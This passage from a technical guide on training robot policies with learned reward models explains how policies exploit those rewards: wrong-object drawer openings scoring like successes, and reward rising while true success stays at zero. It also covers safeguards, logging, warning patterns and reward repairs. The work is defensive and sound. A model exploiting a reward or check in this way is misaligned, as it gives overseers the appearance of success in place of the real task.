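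Some of Moya and colleagues' assumptions are too strict for robots. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer, but Robometer's success threshold missed 27% of successful drawer attempts. They also assume that the developer has no other information about correctness. Demonstrations of the task done properly can provide some, and a behavior-cloning loss passes it on to the policy for the situations the demonstrations cover.

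## Setting the safeguards, watching the run and repairing the reward

To choose how strong to make anchors and disagreement penalties, a developer needs labeled attempts, in which a person or a simulator has recorded what the robot did. Neither safeguard provides information about the true outcome, and the reward model's score cannot replace these labels.

In Luo and colleagues' runs from the second starting policy, Robometer's average score rose by .061 when the policy trained on Robometer and by .056 when it trained on the simulator's completion signal. Wrong-object failures rose only when the policy trained on Robometer, by 3.8 points. In a stacking experiment with the older reward model LIV, a selector trained on the true outcome improved from 20 to 63 successes in 64 attempts, yet its average LIV score fell.

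In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to place a nut on a peg, using a general-purpose vision-language model to judge at every step whether the task was done. The reward rose during training, but the true success rate stayed at zero.

### Choosing the strengths

The number of labels determines how small a change the developer can detect. If the developer measures a rate p on n attempts before training and n after, the 95% margin on the change is about 1.96 · √(2p(1 − p)/n). For a rate near 20%, that is 18 points with 40 attempts, 10 points with 120 and 5 points with 512. In an early robot study by Luo and colleagues, wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after training on Robometer, but with 40 trials per policy the rise could have been chance. So 120 labeled attempts per setting can reveal a serious problem but can't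 rule out a modest one. The developer should also keep some scenes for the final evaluation, because when several settings are compared on the same scenes, the best score is partly due to luck.

A sensible order is to set the anchor or correction size first, then the penalty weight, then the stopping rule. The anchor affects which attempts the policy makes, the reward models' disagreement depends on those attempts, and the best time to stop depends on both. No experiment has directly tested this order.

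For an anchor, the developer can start with one strong enough that the policy barely changes, train for a few rounds, label the results, and repeat with an anchor about a third as strong. The developer should keep the weakest anchor at which success clearly rises and no named failure becomes more common. If a named failure becomes more common at every strength where success rises, the developer should stop tuning the anchor and repair the reward.

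For a residual policy, measurements of the base policy can narrow the range for the correction limit c before any training. If the correction can add at most c per step and the base policy removes a fraction k of any displacement at each step, the hand can end up at most about c/k off course. That distance should be larger than the base policy's usual miss and smaller than the distance to the nearest wrong object. If the gripper usually misses by 1 cm, the next handle is 12 cm away and k is 5%, c should be between 0.5 mm and 6 mm. This doesn't help if the base policy already heads for the wrong handle.

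The labeled attempts also show whether any disagreement penalty can work. The weight λ has to be large enough to push the named failure's reward below average and small enough to leave successes above it:

(r̄_W − r̄)/(u_W − ū) < λ < (r̄_S − r̄)/(u_S − ū).

Here W marks the named failure, S marks successes, r̄ and ū without a subscript are averages over all attempts, and both differences in disagreement are positive. For example, Robometer's drawer averages are .61 for wrong-object failures, .64 for successes and .32 overall. Suppose the corresponding disagreements are .20, .18 and .10. The weight then has to lie between 2.9 and 4. If the disagreement about successes were .25, the upper limit would fall to 2.1, below the lower limit, and no weight would work. If the models disagree less about successes than they do on average, there is no upper limit.

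The developer should write the stopping rule before the run starts. Evaluating 120 attempts at each of four checkpoints takes 480 labels, less than a tenth of the 5,040 attempts in one of Luo and colleagues' training runs. A reasonable rule is to stop when a named failure has risen by 10 points, success has fallen by 10 points from its best, or the reward score has risen over two checkpoints without a gain in success. Because of the margin of error, this rule would probably have missed the 3.8-point rise from the second starting policy.

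| Setting | Too little restraint | Too much restraint |
|---|---|---|
| KL or behavior-cloning anchor | Success drops in the first rounds and the movements stop resembling the demonstrations | Success and failure rates stay where they started, even with a true success signal |
| Correction size | Early attempts become erratic and the base policy's skill disappears | The robot keeps making the same near misses |
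| Disagreement penalty | Disagreement climbs along with the reward score | The robot repeats its most familiar movements, and disagreement falls below its starting level |
| Stopping rule | Success falls while the reward score still rises | Training ends while success is rising and named failures are flat |

### A control run on true success

If a simulator can check the task, the developer should train a second policy as a control, using the true success signal and the same starting policy, algorithm, anchor and number of attempts. If a named failure grows only under the learned reward, the reward is the cause. If the control policy doesn't improve either, the anchor is too strong or the run is too short.

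The control also shows how much improvement was possible. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a policy that started at 55.6% success on a simulated benchmark. The control, trained on the simulator's own reward, reached 60.7%, and the best of their learned rewards reached 58.9%, a gain of 3.3 points out of about 5 available. Under the same procedure, Robometer reached 57.4% and RoboReward-8B ended below the starting policy, at 53.4%. Summing the outputs of three learned rewards gave 55.3%, so a developer should test a combined reward as carefully as a new one. With only one training run per reward, the smaller differences may be noise.

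The control should give its reward at the same times as the learned reward. In Luo and colleagues' drawer task, one control run with a single reward at the end of each attempt raised success by 19.1 points, while three runs with a reward at every step averaged 13.3.

Attempts should also last a fixed time in both runs, because ending them when the task is actually solved gives the policy a hint about the true outcome. Gumbsch and colleagues turned off early endings for this reason.

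### What to log

At every checkpoint, the developer should run the policy from the same starting scenes and record:

- **Reward score:** the average, and the share of all attempts that fail but score like successes. Luo and colleagues use a threshold of .5 for Robometer.
- **True success:** the total, and how many successes also caused a named side effect.
- **Named failures:** a separate rate for each class.
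- **Distance from the base policy:** the KL divergence for a whole attempt, or the average size of the correction.
- **Disagreement:** the average for each type of outcome.

Counting only clean successes can considerably change the measured gain from training. Over eight drawer runs, Robometer training raised success by 10.0 points, but 5.1 of those points came from attempts that also pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. Control training raised success by 14.5 points, of which 3.7 came from such attempts. The clean gain was 4.8 points with Robometer and 10.8 with the control.

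Every evaluation has to use the same sampler, the procedure that turns noise into movements. Luo and colleagues' second starting policy succeeded in 23.0% of attempts with the 5-step sampler used for training and 31.4% with its original 100-step sampler. A developer who measured the starting policy with 5 steps and the trained policy with 100 could mistake this difference for learning.

### Warning patterns

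The developer should first check whether success and a named failure are rising together. A useful measure is how many points the failure gains for each point of success. In the main drawer experiment, this was about 1.1 with Robometer and 0.1 with the control. If the two are rising together, the developer should pause the run and repair the reward, since gentler training would only slow both increases.

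If the reward score rises and the success rate doesn't, the policy has probably found a type of failure that scores well and that nobody has identified yet. The developer can watch the highest-scoring failed attempts, name the mistake they share and count how often it occurs in earlier checkpoints as well. If the success rate rises and then falls while the score keeps climbing, the failure is replacing successes. The best earlier checkpoint may still be usable, depending on its failure rates.

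Success can also rise while the score stays flat or falls, as with LIV. That is harmless if the policy isn't training on that score, but it shows that the reward model is a poor guide for this task. Rising disagreement among the reward models means that the policy is reaching situations where their scores are unreliable, so a person should review those videos first. A steadily growing distance from the base policy means little by itself, but a sudden jump may mean that one bad update has damaged the policy.

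### When the check flags the reward

If the check on the starting policy predicts that a failure will grow, the easiest response is to score the same labeled videos with other reward models. This takes no robot time, but the developer has to repeat it for each task. Wu and colleagues collected 60 attempts per task on real robots, scored them, and retrained the policy by behavior cloning with more weight on the high-scoring attempts. The table shows successes in 60 trials for two of their four tasks, with scores from a general-purpose vision-language model and from a version of it trained to estimate progress.

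| Task | Before | General-purpose scorer | Specialized scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The same general-purpose scorer did a lot of harm on one task and worked very well on the other. A person could have labeled all 60 attempts by hand, which would probably have been safer for the drawer.

#### Putting the other objects back

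Luo and colleagues' main repair removes the credit that a wrong-object failure earns for moving the wrong object. It works in a simulator:

1. After an attempt, restore the simulator to its state at each of the eight moments that the reward model sees.
2. Move every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, leaving the robot and the named objects where they were.
3. Render the images again and give them to Robometer with the original instruction.

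If the robot has opened only the upper drawer, the new images show both drawers as they were at the start, with the robot's arm nearby. Robometer's average score for the starting policy's wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, while its average for successes fell from .64 to .61. In the stacking task, the average for wrong-object stacks fell from .67 to .01. The check therefore predicted no growth in either task.

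The table gives the results after training. The "no reset" row is a control in which Luo and colleagues rendered the images a second time without moving anything.

| Reward | Stacking: success | Stacking: wrong object | Drawer: success | Drawer: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 19% | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| Re-rendered, objects put back | 82% | 0% | 31% | 16% |
| Re-rendered, no reset | 8% | 59% | 28% | 26% |
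| Zero reward if another object moves | – | – | 5% | 6% |

The results with objects put back are averages over three runs per task. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Success rates were similar, at 18.3% and 17.5% respectively. The repaired policies were tested later, so changes in the setup could have had some effect on the results, but the gap in wrong-drawer openings is large and matches the simulation.

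The repair needs no outcome labels, but it needs the position of every object. A simulator with this information can often check success directly, and in the drawer task the repaired reward did no better than that direct check. Re-rendering is most useful when there are many tasks and nobody has written success conditions for them.

It also hides side effects. A robot that opens the right drawer but damages something else gets full credit, because the images given to Robometer show the other object back in place. And it would fail on a task that requires moving an unnamed object, such as a box blocking the drawer.

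#### Repairs that failed

Two simpler ideas didn't work. One was to subtract the score under an instruction naming the wrong drawer, but doing so still ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

The other was to give no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer at least that far, so training removed most of the successes along with the failures. A looser threshold might do better but would need tuning for each task.

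#### Training a classifier on labeled outcomes

On a physical robot, where nobody can reset the objects in a recorded video, labels are the most direct way to repair the reward. Luo and colleagues' small success classifier, which they multiplied by Robometer's score in earlier runs, also worked alone. Across six runs from the second starting policy, it raised success by 15.8 points, about as much as the combined score did, and did not increase wrong-object failures. Robometer added no measurable improvement, so the gain came from the labels.

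The choice of attempts to label probably matters as much as the number. Of the classifier's 384 training attempts, 288 came from policies at several stages of development, including some already trained on learned rewards, so the data included the mistakes that such training produces. A developer who labels only the starting policy's attempts may get a weaker classifier, which the new policy could learn to exploit. One remedy is to run a short pilot, label a sample of its attempts, retrain the classifier and start again from the original policy. The stacking task needed more labels, 456 in one version and 2,536 in another.

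### Rewriting the instruction from demonstrations

Gumbsch and colleagues' method, Demo2Reward, changes the instruction given to the reward model and leaves the model's weights alone. The reward model is a general-purpose vision-language model that answers 1 if the task is complete and 0 if not. The method needs three to ten demonstrations, with each frame labeled as complete or not.

It cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive frames. A second vision-language model sees the current instruction, its error rates and some clips that it got wrong, and proposes a new instruction. The method keeps the proposal only if it improves

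(share of unfinished clips judged unfinished) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips judged finished).

After ten separate searches of 100 proposals each, the best instruction is kept unchanged during training. The table shows how results on the demonstration clips changed for four tasks.

| Task | Unfinished clips judged finished | Finished clips judged finished |
|---|---|---|
| Place a can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
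| Put a round nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The small weight of 0.01 makes the method strict. An instruction that always leads to the answer 0, and so never gives a reward, scores 1.00, while the final square-nut instruction scores only 1.0007. Gumbsch and colleagues repeat the search to avoid getting stuck at an instruction that always leads to 0. A developer whose policy rarely earns any reward could raise the weight.

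The stricter reward trained better policies. In simulation, success improved by as much as 40% over other learned rewards, and on one task it nearly matched training on the true reward. After about 100 attempts at putting a lid on a pot, a real robot's success was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to that with a handwritten success check.

Demo2Reward can correct a reward model that signals success too early. It probably won't fix a wrong-object failure, because its negative examples all come from the unfinished parts of successful demonstrations, where the robot never acts on the wrong object. Its search for a better instruction could also use labeled failures from the starting policy, but a better instruction won't help if the model's reward doesn't depend on which drawer the instruction names.

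Some of the new instructions also rely on odd cues, such as a small green dot near a simulated coffee machine or a blue stick described as red. These cues matched the demonstrations but could fail if the camera or lighting changes. Gumbsch and colleagues warn about this kind of overfitting.

### Training the reward model on synthetic failures

*DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) retrains the reward model on failures generated in a simulator. The software plans a grasp and a path for a pick-and-place task, then spoils some attempts by turning off collision avoidance, shifting the grasp so that the gripper closes on air, or rotating the hand until the object falls. Automatic checks discard attempts in which the intended mistake didn't happen.

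Each frame gets a progress label that rises until the mistake and then falls. The pipeline produced about 12,500 attempts, and Fang and colleagues added about 14,100 from existing datasets.

The resulting model's average error was .081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .230 for RoboReward-8B and .366 for Robometer. Removing failures from its training data raised the error to .131. The comparison favors DenseReward because the test labels follow the same rules as its training labels. On real-robot videos, its error rose to .259, still below RoboReward-8B's .484.

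Training on a real robot used a reward that combined DenseReward's score with a true completion signal. Success at stacking cups rose from 60% without the learned score to 80% with it, and success at putting a ball in a basket rose from 40% to 70%. These are differences of two and three successes in 10 trials, so they could be chance. The true signal also limited what the policy could gain by exploiting the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about training on DenseReward alone.

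The synthetic failures include collisions, missed grasps and drops, but not wrong-object failures. The same software could probably create wrong-object failures by planning the grasp on a neighboring object, which would supply the examples that Luo and colleagues recommend. A developer without a simulator can use the released model but still has to run the check on it.

The table matches common situations to a safeguard and what it requires.

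| Situation | Safeguard | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator can check the task | Train on the true success signal | A success condition |
| A simulator knows object positions, but the task has no success condition | Re-rendered reward | A list of the objects each instruction names |
| A real robot, and the reward overrates a named failure | Classifier trained on outcomes | A few hundred labels, some from a pilot run |
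| The reward declares success too early | Demo2Reward | 3 to 10 demonstrations with labeled frames |
| The reward overlooks drops and collisions | DenseReward or a similar model | The released model, or a simulator and computing power to train one |
| Reward models disagree most about the named failure | Disagreement penalty | Several reward models and labeled attempts |
| The reward passes the check, and the base policy narrowly misses | Small residual correction | The size of the usual miss and the distance to the nearest wrong object |
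| The reward passes the check, but rare behavior is a concern | Small KL budget for the whole attempt | A base policy that is already good |
| No labels and no simulator | Postpone training on the reward | At least 120 labeled attempts |
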